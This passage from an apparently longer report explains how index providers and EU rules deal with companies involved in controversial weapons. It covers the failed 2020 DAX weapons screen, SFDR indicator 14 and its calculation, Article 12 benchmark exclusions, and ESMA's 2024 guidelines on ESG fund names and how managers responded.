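- Index providers already leave out companies whose shares are too hard to trade. These exclusions are far larger than the one the signatories wanted.
- An index weighted by market value is not the "true market portfolio" of financial theory. It gives the average performance of the market, and removing the weapons makers would barely change that average.
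- MSCI offered the exclusion as a paid option, which fell short of what was at stake ethically. Amenc accused much of the industry of treating ESG as a business opportunity.

Scientific Beta had its own interest in the dispute. It sold no broad indices weighted by market value, so the change would have cost it nothing. It promised clients a free ESG option from June 2019. This option would also exclude tobacco and coal companies, among others, and would remove fewer than 5 percent of stocks. Scientific Beta also planned to ask clients whether the option should become the default, with a right to opt out.

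Amenc's first two points show that MSCI could have removed the producers without spoiling its index as a measure of the market. They don't fully answer MSCI, because a large fund would struggle to buy hard-to-trade shares but can easily buy shares in a weapons maker. Investors who exclude companies can also use an unscreened index to see what their exclusions cost them. But the provider could meet that need by continuing to sell an unscreened version, so the need doesn't settle which version should be the default.

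### The DAX consultation of 2020

STOXX, which had received the letter, came closest to granting the request. It is owned by the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse and runs the DAX, Germany's main share index, which then contained 30 companies. One of them, the payments company Wirecard, admitted in June 2020 that almost €2 billion of its reported cash did not exist. Wirecard stayed in the index for nearly two months after filing for insolvency. On 5 October, STOXX opened a consultation on stricter rules.

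Most of the proposals concerned size, profits and accounts, but STOXX also proposed to exclude companies that earned more than 10 percent of their revenue from controversial weapons. The rule would have applied to the DAX and its sister indices for smaller companies and technology companies. It was milder than MSCI's optional screen, which excluded companies with any revenue from such weapons. Deutsche Börse expected the rule to remove only one company, from the MDAX index of mid-sized companies (Bailey, 2020, *Dax 30 rule changes get only two cheers*).

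Commentators named Airbus as the company at risk of exclusion because one of its subsidiaries maintains missiles for France's nuclear weapons. But Airbus might not have failed the screen. Most of its revenue comes from passenger aircraft, and nuclear missile work probably made up less than a tenth of the total. The outcome would have depended on which weapons and which revenue STOXX counted.

Groups on several sides of the market objected:

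- Deutsches Aktieninstitut's *DAX-Reform* (2020) gave the view of listed companies. No leading international index had such a criterion, and Germany should not go its own way again.
- DSW (2020), an association of private shareholders, welcomed ESG criteria in principle but found it arbitrary to pick out weapons alone. It also expected trouble in deciding when a company met the test, since many investors object to the banks that finance the weapons as well.
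- Arms industry representatives complained that the rule would discriminate against their companies when they sought outside capital, as Winter (2020), in *Der Dax auf neuem Kurs*, reported.

The arms industry's complaint is useful evidence for supporters of exclusion, because the companies apparently agreed with Borremans that being excluded from a main index could make capital harder to get.

On 24 November STOXX adopted most of the reform but dropped the weapons rule. Stephan Flägel, in charge of indices at STOXX's parent company, Qontigo, said more than 600 participants had responded, with "very mixed opinions" on sustainability. Many had asked whether sustainability criteria should play any part in choosing DAX members, according to Deutsche Börse's *German Benchmark Index DAX Will Be Strengthened By Additional Qualification Criteria* (2020). Flägel pointed out that Qontigo had launched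 a separate DAX 50 ESG index in March.

Accounts of the responses conflict. Winter wrote that a majority rejected the weapons rule. Lawyers at K&L Gates wrote in National Law Review's *Reform of the DAX, The German Blue Chip Stock Market Index* (2021) that a narrow majority supported it, but that STOXX dropped it anyway, mainly because respondents wanted ESG criteria kept separate from the DAX criteria. Deutsche Börse gave no figures in its announcement.

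Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's new stock exchange rules fail to allay climate concerns* quoted Barbara Happe of the campaign group Urgewald, who called Germany's ambition to become a centre of sustainable finance "merely a fig leaf". She objected that Deutsche Börse would not bar even makers of nuclear weapons. In September 2021 the DAX grew from 30 to 40 companies, and Airbus (2021) announced that it was one of the new members.

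### Why the default did not change

Petry, Fichtner and Heemskerk argued in *Steering Capital* (2021) that index providers exercise a growing private authority because they steer investment through the indices they create and maintain. The DAX reform is an example of their power over companies. From 2021, companies in the index had to publish audited annual reports and quarterly statements or face removal after a 30-day warning. New members also needed an audit committee and two sets of accounts showing a positive operating result. Wirecard would have passed the profit test with its invented earnings, but respondents broadly accepted these conditions.

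The reform also weakens the argument that a mainstream index must mirror the market. STOXX kept large companies out of the DAX for having losses or no audit committee, and users still treated the index as the measure of German shares. The accepted conditions protect investors from losing money on badly run companies. Investors disagreed about the weapons rule, which was meant to protect other people. Bailey, writing about the DAX, thought that such "subjective requirements" blurred the line between building an index and managing a portfolio, and preferred separate screened indices.

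Amenc's explanation was that a provider that sells a screened index at extra cost loses that income if it screens the main index for everyone. This may well have influenced MSCI and S&P Dow Jones Indices, but it does not fit STOXX, which proposed the weapons rule seven months after launching the DAX 50 ESG. STOXX dropped the proposal after hearing from users.

Disagreement among index users explains more. A provider can sell a screened index to the investors who want it without consulting anyone else. To change its main index, it needs those who don't want the change to at least tolerate it, including fund managers who have promised clients the whole market and companies that would be removed. The 176 signatories were a small, largely Swiss part of those with a stake in the main indices, and they had compromised among themselves over nuclear weapons. Each provider also had a reason to wait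 for the others, as the Deutsches Aktieninstitut showed when it cited the lack of any such rule abroad. The signatories tried to overcome this by writing to five providers at once, but they could not make them act together.

Optional indices met little of this resistance. The DAX 50 ESG excludes companies involved in controversial weapons, tobacco, thermal coal, nuclear power and military contracts, according to ETF Strategy's *Qontigo introduces DAX 50 ESG index*. In February 2021, three months after dropping the much narrower weapons rule for the DAX, STOXX proposed a military-contracting screen for another optional index, the EURO STOXX 50 ESG. Respondents to that consultation agreed with most of the proposed changes, according to STOXX's *Results of Market Consultation on changes to the methodology* (2021).

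The exclusion has since spread even to products for investors who want to own arms companies. A STOXX index of European defence companies, which a BlackRock fund tracks, leaves out companies involved in weapons such as cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines, according to ISS STOXX's *BlackRock and STOXX collaborate to launch BlackRock's European defence ETF*. UBS, whose Swiss asset management arm signed the 2019 letter, now lets its sustainable funds hold companies that earn more than 10 percent of their turnover from military goods. It still bars investment in what it considers controversial weapons, including nuclear bombs, as Swissinfo's *UBS sustainable funds can invest in weapons manufacturers* reported.

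STOXX relies on Sustainalytics to identify companies involved in controversial weapons for the DAX 50 ESG. STOXX's *Results of Market Consultation* (2023) describes this screen as "fully aligned" with indicator 14, the measure of controversial-weapons holdings in the EU's disclosure rules.

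## The controversial-weapons indicator in the EU disclosure rules

Indicator 14 under the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) is the share of a firm's investments in companies that make or sell controversial weapons. Fund managers, insurers and other investment firms that consider the harm done by companies they invest in must report it in a yearly statement, along with a standard set of other adverse-impact indicators. Firms with more than 500 employees must publish the statement, while smaller ones may instead explain why they do not consider such harm.

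A firm only has to report its exposure and can keep the shares. But the indicator also gave the EU a short official list of controversial weapons and became part of the test for whether a fund may call an investment sustainable.

### Wording

The indicator's full name in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2022) is "Exposure to controversial weapons (anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons)". A company counts if it is "involved in the manufacture or selling" of any of these weapons. Reporting firms give the current and previous year's figures, an explanation, and any actions they have taken or plan to take.

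Each of the four weapon types has its own treaty, signed between 1972 and 2008. The indicator does not count work on nuclear weapons, which the 2017 treaty bans for its members, or work on depleted uranium or white phosphorus. A fund that holds BAE Systems, which builds submarines, and Thales, which makes missile components, can therefore report zero exposure.

The test covers a dealer who sells cluster munitions without making them. Read literally, it does not cover a company that only stores or transports them, a laboratory that is still developing a weapon, or a bank that lends to a producer.

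### From two weapons to four

The three European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, drafted the indicator. Their first version, in the *Joint Consultation Paper ESG disclosures* (April 2020), covered only "land mines and cluster bombs" and would have required firms to report "any investment" in a company that made or sold them.

In September 2019 an expert group proposed a list of exclusions for EU climate benchmarks, which included companies involved in controversial weapons. The supervisors adapted that exclusion into an indicator because they wanted some of their indicators to capture significant harm.

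The European Supervisory Authorities received 165 responses to their draft, with more than 3,000 pages of material. According to their *Final Report on draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2021), most respondents wanted fewer than the draft's 32 mandatory indicators, preferring between three and seventeen. Many also objected that the data did not exist, or that firms would have to buy it from a few powerful vendors.

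The weapons indicator had some support even among these critics. The insurance and pensions supervisor's advisory groups, drawn from the industry and its customers, sent a joint response. In it, one member wanted the social indicators to stay voluntary for now but was willing to make an exception for human rights and controversial weapons.

The same response contained a proposal to report on "weapons that violate fundamental humanitarian principles through their normal use", which is nearly the phrase in the Norwegian wealth fund's guidelines. The proposal's examples were the four types now in the indicator, plus nuclear weapons. The supervisors added chemical and biological weapons to their list and left nuclear weapons out.

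| | Draft of April 2020 | Final report of February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory indicators for companies | 32 | 14 |
| Weapons covered | Land mines and cluster bombs | Anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, chemical and biological weapons |
| What firms report | Any investment | Share of investments |
| Calculation | Over the whole year | Average of at least four quarter-ends |

The longer list made little practical difference, since Sustainalytics found no companies involved in chemical or biological weapons in 2025. The new wording for the other two types may matter more. "Anti-personnel mines" leaves out anti-vehicle mines, which "land mines" would have included, and "cluster munitions" covers shells and rockets as well as bombs. Both are the treaties' own terms.

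In their response, the advisory groups also suggested naming each company with a particular problem, and forbidding the name "ESG index" unless every indicator had been calculated for all the companies in the index. Both ideas would have given investors more information, but the Commission adopted the indicator in April 2022 as the supervisors had worded it, without either of them. Investors see a percentage but not the companies behind it. Funds must list their fifteen largest holdings in their periodic reports, but a small landmine producer would rarely be among them.

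### Calculating the share

The Commission's annex sets out formulas for several of the indicators but none for the weapons share. The wording implies this one for any given date:

share = value of holdings in involved companies / value of all investments.

The annex belongs to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1288*, which requires firms to calculate the indicators on at least four dates in a calendar year and publish the average by 30 June of the following year. Suppose a fund is worth €100 million throughout the year and sells its shares in a cluster munitions producer in two steps.

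| Date | Holdings in involved companies | All investments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | €2 million | €100 million | 2% |
| 30 June | €2 million | €100 million | 2% |
| 30 September | €1 million | €100 million | 1% |
| 31 December | €0 | €100 million | 0% |
| **Average for the year** | | | **1.25%** |

The fund would have reported zero with a single calculation at the end of December. The supervisors wanted to discourage such "window dressing", in which a manager sells an embarrassing holding shortly before the reporting date. Their draft would have covered every day of the year, but most respondents who addressed the point found that too burdensome. A manager who knows the four dates could still sell before each one and buy the shares back afterwards, but would pay trading fees.

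The indicator counts a fund's whole holding in a company, however small the company's weapons business is. If cluster munitions bring in 0.1 percent of an industrial group's revenue, a €2 million holding in the group still adds €2 million to the numerator. Under the carbon footprint indicator, by contrast, a fund whose holding equals 1 percent of the combined value of a company's shares and debt is assigned 1 percent of the company's emissions. The weapons indicator therefore shows how much money is in companies with any involvement, not how many weapons they produce.

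The European Supervisory Authorities' *Consolidated questions and answers (Q&A) on the SFDR* (2024) explain that the denominator, "all investments", includes government bonds, derivatives, deposits and cash as well as company shares. If €40 million of the fund is in government bonds, a €2 million holding in the producer is 2 percent of all investments but 3.3 percent of the money in companies. The official statement covers the whole firm rather than one fund, so for a manager with €10 billion in total, the same holding is 0.02 percent.

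Firms may subtract bets against a company's shares, but only from their holdings in the same company. If a fund owns €2 million of a landmine producer's shares and has bet €1.5 million against them, it counts €0.5 million. If it has bet €3 million, it counts zero and cannot use the extra €1 million to offset shares in another producer.

### From reporting to exclusion

The indicator also bears on whether an investment counts as sustainable under SFDR. A sustainable investment must contribute to an environmental or social objective, "do no significant harm" to any such objective, and be in a company with good governance. Managers must explain how they took the adverse-impact indicators into account when they judged harm.

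If a corporate group builds wind turbines and also makes cluster munitions, a fund might want to count its shares in the group as a sustainable investment because the turbines contribute to an environmental objective. The fund would then have to explain publicly why a cluster munitions producer does no significant harm.

SFDR sets no limit that determines when harm is significant. In the 2024 Q&A published by the European Supervisory Authorities, the Commission answered that firms must make their own assessment and disclose their assumptions. A manager could in principle argue that the harm is not significant because munitions bring in so little of the group's revenue. The Commission also said that a plan to stop the harm in future may not be enough. By that reasoning, a producer's promise to leave the business in three years may not make its shares a sustainable investment today.

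Managers had good reasons to set their limit at zero for controversial weapons. A company either makes or sells them or does not, so a limit above zero would need a second measure, such as revenue. Excluding the producers also lowers returns only slightly, as MSCI's screened indexes show.

The controversial-weapons indicator differs from the others because it started as an exclusion, for products that many investors already refused to finance. The European Supervisory Authorities also seemed to encourage a limit of zero in 2020, when they wrote that "any positive value" for a mandatory indicator counts as a principal adverse impact. But that can't fully explain the limit, because the same rule applied to greenhouse gas emissions, which every company has. If any positive value also meant significant harm, no company could be a sustainable investment. The supervisors noted that firms might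 use the same indicators differently to identify principal adverse impacts and to assess significant harm.

How much of a fund the harm test affects depends on the fund's type. Article 9 funds, named after the SFDR article that covers them, have sustainable investment as their objective and may hold little else, so they cannot hold a mine producer. Article 8 funds promote environmental or social characteristics and may make only some sustainable investments. If such a fund promises to put 20 percent of its money in sustainable investments, the harm test does not stop it from holding a mine producer in the other 80 percent.

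The EU taxonomy, which classifies environmentally sustainable activities, provides a second route to exclusion. An activity qualifies only if the company carrying it out meets minimum safeguards based on OECD guidelines for multinational enterprises and UN principles on business and human rights. In their 2021 report, the European Supervisory Authorities added a requirement that funds disclose whether their sustainable investments meet the same standards.

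These standards cover corporate conduct in general and don't list forbidden weapons. But the taxonomy's article on safeguards also requires companies to observe SFDR's "do no significant harm" principle, which is assessed using indicators that include controversial weapons. In June 2023 the Commission confirmed that managers can count investments in taxonomy-aligned activities as sustainable without a separate harm test under SFDR. If the safeguards didn't cover weapons, a fund could therefore count the group's wind turbine business as sustainable even if the rest of the group made controversial weapons.

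### How many funds used it

Funds adopted the weapons indicator faster than any other. By the end of July 2022, before the detailed reporting rules applied, nearly 200 fund groups had filled in more than 78,000 European ESG Templates, the standard data files they use to tell distributors how a fund handles sustainability. In almost 88 percent of the templates for Article 8 funds and over 96 percent of those for Article 9 funds, they reported that the fund considered its exposure to controversial weapons. For fossil fuels, the Article 8 figure was only 68 percent.

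The rules for selling funds may have been one reason. From 2 August 2022, EU financial advisers had to take account of clients' sustainability preferences, and a fund could meet these by considering adverse impacts. Controversial weapons were an easy choice because excluding them removed few companies, whereas a serious fossil-fuel policy could affect a large part of the portfolio.

A fund can consider the indicator without excluding companies, and the same templates show a gap between the two. Only 17.7 percent of them, or about 13,800, reported an exclusion of "unconventional weapons", which a fund could claim only if it was in the prospectus. About 38,000 templates were for Article 8 or Article 9 funds, so at most 36 percent of these had a written commitment, even if they accounted for every reported exclusion. Some of the rest may have avoided the producers under a firm-wide policy, which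 the template did not capture.

In the regulation's preamble, the European Commission complained that firms presented some exclusion strategies as effective when these removed only a few investments, or only those that the law already forbade. The regulation therefore requires funds to disclose which exclusions bind them and what effect these have. A controversial-weapons screen can have both limits, since it removes only a handful of companies from a global index, and a Belgian fund is already barred from investing in mine producers.

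The small number of producers also limits what clients can learn from the indicator. Judging by the weight that MSCI's screen removes, a fund that tracked the whole MSCI World index would probably report exposure of less than half a percent. A screened fund would report zero, and both figures could reassure a client who did not know how little exposure a broad fund has even without a screen.

### Missing definitions and uncertain data

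The annex defines 29 terms but does not define "controversial weapons". It names the four types without referring to the treaties that define them. For example, the cluster munitions convention exempts some munitions with nine submunitions, but a firm has to decide for itself whether the indicator covers them.

The indicator also doesn't define "involved". For fossil fuels, the European Commission specified that a company counts if it gets "any revenues" from a list of activities, including storage and transport, but it gave no such rule for weapons. It is therefore unclear whether the indicator covers a company that makes fuses for cluster shells, or a holding company that owns 30 percent of a producer. MSCI's ownership test would exclude that holding company. Another firm could read the indicator more narrowly, not count the holding company, and report a lower figure for the same portfolio.

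Many firms leave these decisions to data vendors, whose definitions differ. The vendors must find out what companies make, often in countries that have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, where producers have little reason to report to European investors.

For assets not listed on a stock exchange, the data can come from the owner or manager. GRESB, which collects sustainability data on property and infrastructure, has a form for this. Under *Indicator 14*, GRESB asks whether the entity was involved in making or selling controversial weapons. The answer is yes or no, and GRESB requires no evidence. That is probably good enough for an office block or a toll road, but it would be a weak check on an industrial company.

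Gaps in the data tend to make the reported share too low. If €10 million of the €100 million fund is in private companies that no vendor has researched, and the manager includes that amount in the denominator but not the numerator, the manager is treating those companies as if they had no involvement in controversial weapons. A manager that reports zero may have found no producers after checking every company, or after checking only the companies it could.

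Derivatives cause a different problem, because a fund's exposure depends on how it measures them. A swap that tracks €1 million of a producer's shares might itself be worth only €20,000. In a €100 million fund, the exposure is 0.02 percent if the fund counts the value of the swap, but 1 percent if it counts the value of the shares.

### The changes proposed in December 2023

The Commission asked the supervisors to review the indicators in April 2022, the same month it adopted them. The resulting proposals, in the European Supervisory Authorities' *Final Report on draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2023), would have dealt with some of these problems:

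- Firms would have converted derivatives into the economic exposure they create, so the swap in the example would have counted as €1 million.
- Firms would have disclosed how much of each indicator came from companies' own data and how much they had estimated or assumed.
- Funds would have published the limits they used for each indicator in the "do no significant harm" test, so clients could have checked whether the limit for weapons really was zero.
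- Firms would have counted a company's suppliers and customers only if the company itself reported on them.

The supervisors also considered changing the denominator from all investments to "relevant" ones, which might have excluded government bonds from the calculation of company indicators. Respondents were almost evenly split. The supervisors kept the existing method, partly because changing it would have made figures harder to compare across years.

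The supervisors' summary of changes covers many indicators but not the one on weapons, which uses the word "involved". A new tobacco indicator originally covered exposure to companies "involved in" growing and producing tobacco. The supervisors changed this to "active in" to match the EU's corporate reporting standards and remove uncertainty about what involvement meant. A similar change might have made the weapons indicator clearer.

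The proposals also drew on experience with the first full statements, which firms published in June 2023. The European Supervisory Authorities concluded that the indicator for companies without processes to monitor international standards of conduct gave little meaningful information, and proposed making it optional. They did not make that criticism of the weapons indicator.

None of the changes became law. The supervisors had avoided larger ones because the Commission was already reconsidering SFDR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an SFDR reform that would repeal the delegated regulation.

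The rules for EU climate benchmarks exclude companies involved in controversial weapons, but they did not define the term. In December 2024, ESMA, the supervisor for securities markets, answered that national authorities could use the four types in indicator 14 when they applied that exclusion to funds (ESMA 2024). In 2020, the supervisors had based that indicator on the proposed benchmark exclusion.

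## The weapons exclusion in EU climate benchmarks and fund names

The EU regulates two labels for climate indices, the EU Climate Transition Benchmark and the stricter EU Paris-aligned Benchmark. Providers must exclude companies involved in controversial weapons from any index that uses either label. In 2024 ESMA extended this exclusion to funds with words such as "ESG", "green" or "social" in their names. It now applies to thousands of funds, most of which do not track a climate index.

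### Why a climate label excludes weapons

The labels mainly concern emissions, measured in tonnes of greenhouse gases per million euros of company value. This figure must be at least 50 percent lower for a Paris-aligned index, and at least 30 percent lower for a Climate Transition index, than for the market from which the provider picks its companies. Both indices must then cut it by at least 7 percent a year. These limits alone would not keep out a landmine producer with low emissions, and in 2017 MSCI's low-carbon index held companies that would have failed MSCI's weapons screen.

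Lawmakers wanted the labels to cover more than carbon, so the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2089* (2019) requires that the activities behind a labelled index not significantly harm other environmental, social or governance objectives. The regulation does not name any weapons, but it gives the Commission the power to decide which companies to exclude, with advice from a panel drawn from banks, asset managers, companies and environmental groups.

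The Technical Expert Group on Sustainable Finance's *TEG Final Report on Climate Benchmarks and Benchmarks’ ESG Disclosures* (2019) recommended the weapons exclusion for both labels, mainly because a consensus had emerged against landmines and cluster bombs. It added that European countries had signed the treaties and that "the vast majority" of them prohibited investment in controversial weapons. The claim about investment bans seems overstated. A year earlier, Beenes and Uiterwaal counted only 11 states worldwide with laws against investing in cluster munitions, though other states had declared such investment prohibited.

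The group also gave a more general reason for excluding companies that violate global standards. Some people might consider such investments marginal in size, but others would see them as "setting an unfortunate precedent". On this view, a label defined by the EU should not include a cluster-bomb maker, even if removing the company barely changes the portfolio.

The Technical Expert Group recommended no fossil-fuel exclusions for the Climate Transition label, partly because there was no similar consensus among investors. Some avoided only coal for power stations, while others avoided all fossil fuels. The group also argued that every company has some ability to move to a low-carbon economy, and that investors who keep their shares can press a company to change. It did not apply this last argument to weapons, although companies such as Motorola have left that business under pressure.

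One member of the group came from MSCI, which that year refused to remove controversial-weapons makers from its main indexes. Index providers probably found an exclusion tied to an optional label easier to accept, because they could keep these companies in every index without the label.

### What Article 12 excludes

The European Commission turned the advice into law in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1818* (2020). Article 12(1) lists seven kinds of company that a Paris-aligned index must exclude. Climate Transition indices must also exclude the first three.

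| Point | Companies excluded | Revenue threshold | Labels bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Involved in any activities related to controversial weapons | None | Both |
| (b) | Involved in growing and producing tobacco | None | Both |
| (c) | In violation of the UN Global Compact principles or the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises | None | Both |
| (d) | Coal | 1% | Paris-aligned |
| (e) | Oil | 10% | Paris-aligned |
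| (f) | Gas | 50% | Paris-aligned |
| (g) | Electricity generation that emits more than 100 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour | 50% | Paris-aligned |

The Paris-aligned label has required all seven exclusions since the regulation took effect on 23 December 2020. Providers of Climate Transition indices had until 31 December 2022 to apply the first three, and until then only had to disclose whether and how they excluded companies. Article 12(2) also excludes companies that significantly harm an environmental objective such as clean water or biodiversity. This exclusion applies to both labels on the timetable above.

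The European Commission explained the fossil-fuel rules with climate scenarios. In scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, coal use falls by 57 to 99 percent between 2020 and 2050 and oil use by 9 to 93 percent. Gas use could fall by as much as 88 percent or rise by as much as 85 percent, because gas can replace coal for a time. The Commission therefore treated coal most strictly and gas most leniently. It justified the other exclusions in one sentence, on the grounds that Paris-aligned indices should not promote investment in companies that violate global standards. It did not discuss weapons separately or explain why it had added tobacco, which was not on the expert group's list.

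Each fuel has its own test, so a company can stay just under several thresholds. Suppose a group with revenue of €10 billion earns €90 million from coal, €900 million from oil and €4.9 billion from gas. It gets 58.9 percent of its revenue from fossil fuels but passes points (d) to (f), and could stay in a Paris-aligned index if it passed the other tests. If the same group earned €1 million, or 0.01 percent of its revenue, from cluster munitions, the index would have to exclude it.

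A revenue threshold measures how far a company depends on a business that is supposed to shrink. It would be a poor test for cluster munitions, which often come from large industrial groups that earn most of their money elsewhere. Even a threshold of 1 percent, the level used for coal, would let many of these groups through.

The weapons clause is also broader than indicator 14, which covers only makers and sellers of the weapons. Article 12 excludes companies involved in "any activities related to" them. Read literally, the clause covers a laboratory still developing a cluster shell, a firm that stores the shells, and perhaps a bank that lends to the producer. The tobacco clause has no revenue threshold either, but it covers only growers and manufacturers, so a supermarket that sells cigarettes can stay in the benchmark.

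The regulation originally defined controversial weapons as those "referred to" in international treaties and conventions, UN principles and, where applicable, national law. Index providers could read this in several ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to nuclear weapons but allows five states to keep them. Belgian law covers depleted uranium, but the Commission did not say whether the law of the index provider's country, the fund's or the weapons maker's applied. The Commission replaced the definition in 2025 because it had caused "too much uncertainty and confusion", according to MLex's *‘Controversial weapons’ clarified as ‘prohibited’ in EU green benchmarks* (2025).

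### Who decides that a company is in violation

No EU authority publishes a list of the excluded companies. The regulation leaves the decision to index providers, which it calls "benchmark administrators". This is explicit in point (c), the conduct clause, which excludes companies that benchmark administrators "find in violation" of the two standards.

The UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative, has ten broad principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The OECD Guidelines are recommendations from governments to multinational companies on responsible business conduct. Neither was written as a test for an index. The clause does not require a court judgment, and the European Commission did not specify how serious a violation must be or when a company that has reformed may return. Article 12 also does not require the provider to hear the company first, whereas Norway's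 Council on Ethics gives companies a hearing.

A broad conduct clause can cover companies that no product list would include. It applies to banks and software companies as much as to arms manufacturers, and an index provider can use it for harms that lawmakers did not foresee. But two providers can judge the same oil spill or labour dispute differently. The weapons clause has a similar but smaller problem, since providers may disagree about what a company makes or whether a component counts.

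ESMA (2025) noted that the companies excluded may vary with the source or method, so Paris-aligned indices drawn from the same parent index can have different tracking errors. Fund managers who apply the exclusions use their own research, reports from non-governmental organisations, records of corporate controversies or commercial data. Some buy a finished list of excluded companies from a data vendor.

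The transparency rules only partly make up for this. Index providers must publish their methods, including any exclusion criteria they add to the EU's. A provider that relies on estimates for the environmental-harm test in Article 12(2) must also describe its research method and data, or name its vendor and link to the vendor's method. The European Commission set no equally detailed requirement for findings about weapons or conduct.

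### What ESG indices must publish

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1816* (2020) also requires some index providers to report how much of an index is in controversial weapons. It sets out a standard form for explaining how an index takes account of environmental, social and governance factors.

For share and corporate bond indices, providers must report the "weighted average percentage of benchmark constituents in the controversial weapons sector" on the form. If an index includes two producers of such weapons, with weights of 0.3 and 0.2 percent, the provider would presumably report 0.5 percent. Providers must also name the treaties, UN principles or national laws they used to decide which weapons are controversial. Overall ESG ratings are voluntary on the same form. Providers must update the information at least once a year.

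However, they fill in these figures only if they answer "yes" when asked whether the index pursues ESG objectives. The provider of an ordinary broad index such as MSCI World can answer "no" and leave out the weapons figure, even though the index contains a few weapons makers and the figure would inform investors. The provider of an ESG index with a weapons screen must report the figure, which is probably zero.

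The form is still useful for ESG indices outside the two climate labels, which do not have to exclude weapons makers, because it shows investors whether they do. Providers must name their legal sources, so a reader can also tell whether a reported zero covers nuclear weapons. Indicator 14 needs no such explanation because it has a fixed list. The form does not show which companies account for the percentage, however, because the European Commission ruled out scores for individual constituents.

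### From indices to fund names

Until 2024, Article 12 affected a fund mainly if it tracked a labelled index. A manager could call a fund "sustainable" without applying its exclusions. The share of ordinary EU retail funds with an ESG-related term in their names rose from 5 percent in 2019 to 15 percent by mid-2024, according to ESMA, and funds that added such a term attracted extra money in the following quarters.

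ESMA responded with its *Guidelines on funds' names using ESG or sustainability-related terms* (2024), which explain when such a name is unfair, unclear or misleading. The guidelines sort the terms into groups with increasingly strict conditions. ESMA took its list of unacceptable companies from Article 12 rather than drawing up its own.

| Terms in the fund's name | Exclusions from Article 12(1) | Further conditions |
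|---|---|---|
| "Transition", "net-zero", "social", "equality", "governance" and similar | (a) to (c) | At least 80% of investments serve the fund's environmental or social aims; for transition terms, these investments are on a clear and measurable path to transition |
| "Green", "climate", "ESG", "SRI", "impact" and similar | (a) to (g) | The same 80%; for impact terms, these investments also aim for a positive, measurable impact |
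| "Sustainable" and words derived from it | (a) to (g) | The same 80%, and a commitment to invest "meaningfully" in sustainable investments |

The weapons exclusion appears in every row, so a manager cannot avoid it by choosing a milder ESG term. The fossil-fuel rules are easier to avoid, because only the lighter list applies when a name combines an environmental term with a transition term. A "Climate Transition" fund may therefore hold a coal company, which a "Climate" fund may not, but neither may hold a company that makes landmines.

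The guidelines' exclusions also fill a gap in SFDR. SFDR's harm test covers only a fund's sustainable investments, so the fund may be able to hold a landmine producer elsewhere in its portfolio. The exclusions cover the whole portfolio, so a fund with "ESG" in its name must not hold that producer.

The exclusion also applies to index funds. If an index includes an excluded company, the fund must follow a different index, drop the company or remove the term from its name. But a manager does not immediately break the rules if a company already in the portfolio buys a cluster-munitions maker. ESMA treats a temporary deviation that the manager did not choose as a "passive breach", which the manager must correct in the investors' best interest.

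According to the law firm Dillon Eustace's *ESMA publishes Q&A on its fund naming guidelines*, the guidelines applied immediately to funds set up on or after 21 November 2024, while existing funds had until 21 May 2025. The guidelines are not legislation, but national authorities and managers must "make every effort" to comply, and an authority that chooses not to must give ESMA its reasons. Their legal force comes from managers' older duties to act honestly and keep their marketing fair and clear.

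The borrowed wording does not always suit a fund. Point (c) refers to companies that "benchmark administrators" find in violation, but an actively managed fund may have no such administrator. In practice, managers make the finding themselves or buy it. ESMA also left out Article 12(2), so a fund's name does not trigger the separate exclusion for serious environmental harm.

### ESMA's answer on weapons and bonds

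Fund managers inherited the vague definition of controversial weapons along with the list. ESMA addressed this in a published answer three weeks after the guidelines began to apply to new funds. National authorities "may" use the four types in indicator 14 while the benchmark regulation itself does not clarify the term, according to ESMA's *Guidelines on funds' names* (2024). In its announcement the same day, ESMA (2024) wrote more firmly that the reference "should be" indicator 14.

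On either wording, a fund called "ESG" could hold Thales or BAE Systems despite their nuclear work, at least if its national authority followed ESMA. Managers could still exclude more. The answer settled only which weapons count and left the test of involvement unchanged. A company that transports cluster munitions without making or selling them falls outside indicator 14 but still appears to fail Article 12, which covers "any activities". A manager who applied the indicator's whole test would therefore let that company in. The planned reform of the EU's fund categories also includes the weapons clause.

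ESMA answered two other questions at the same time, one of them about green bonds, which finance environmental projects. Company exclusions do not apply to European Green Bonds, a label with its own EU rules. For other green bonds, managers may look at the activities that the money pays for. A sustainable fund may not buy shares in an industrial group that makes both wind turbines and cluster munitions, but on ESMA's wording it could still buy a European Green Bond that the group issues to build turbines.

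The other answer concerned the word "meaningfully". ESMA first proposed that funds with sustainability terms in their names put at least 50 percent of their money in sustainable investments. It then replaced the figure with a commitment to invest meaningfully in them, as the law firm CMS's *ESMA releases Final Report on Guidelines for fund names* explains. In December ESMA reported that national authorities shared the view that less than 50 percent might not be meaningful, which largely restored the original threshold.

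### How managers responded

Managers could change a fund's name, its holdings, or both. Morningstar's *ESMA Guidelines on ESG Funds' Names* (2025) counted about 880 funds that had changed their names in the year to mid-May 2025, roughly a fifth of those the guidelines covered. Of the renamed funds, 508 dropped ESG terms, 304 swapped one for another and 68 added one. The number of funds with such terms fell by only about 8 percent, to 4,220.

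ESMA read the notices that the 25 largest EU fund managers had sent to shareholders about 924 funds with €840 billion in assets. About two thirds of these funds changed their names, and more than half changed their investment policies, mostly to add an explicit reference to the exclusions. Some of the managers may already have applied the exclusions without naming Article 12, so adding the reference does not prove that a fund sold any holdings.

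Of the funds that changed their names, 61 percent removed every ESG term. Most index funds in the sample did so, often because the index itself had a new name. Almost half of the funds that removed them all adopted words like "Screened", "Select" or "Committed", for which the guidelines set no conditions. ESMA warned that these words could become a problem if managers use them to signal the same qualities as the ESG terms.

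A fund that drops its ESG term is no longer bound by the guidelines' weapons exclusion, even if it changed its name only because of the rules on oil companies. Some funds keep their exclusions anyway, either by choice or because their index requires it. A JPMorgan fund replaced "(ESG)" with "Active" and left its exclusions unchanged, and Northern Trust's emerging markets fund still excludes some weapons companies under its new name "Screened". But ESMA tied the weapons exclusion to much more burdensome fossil-fuel rules, which gave some managers a reason to drop the ESG term and avoid both.

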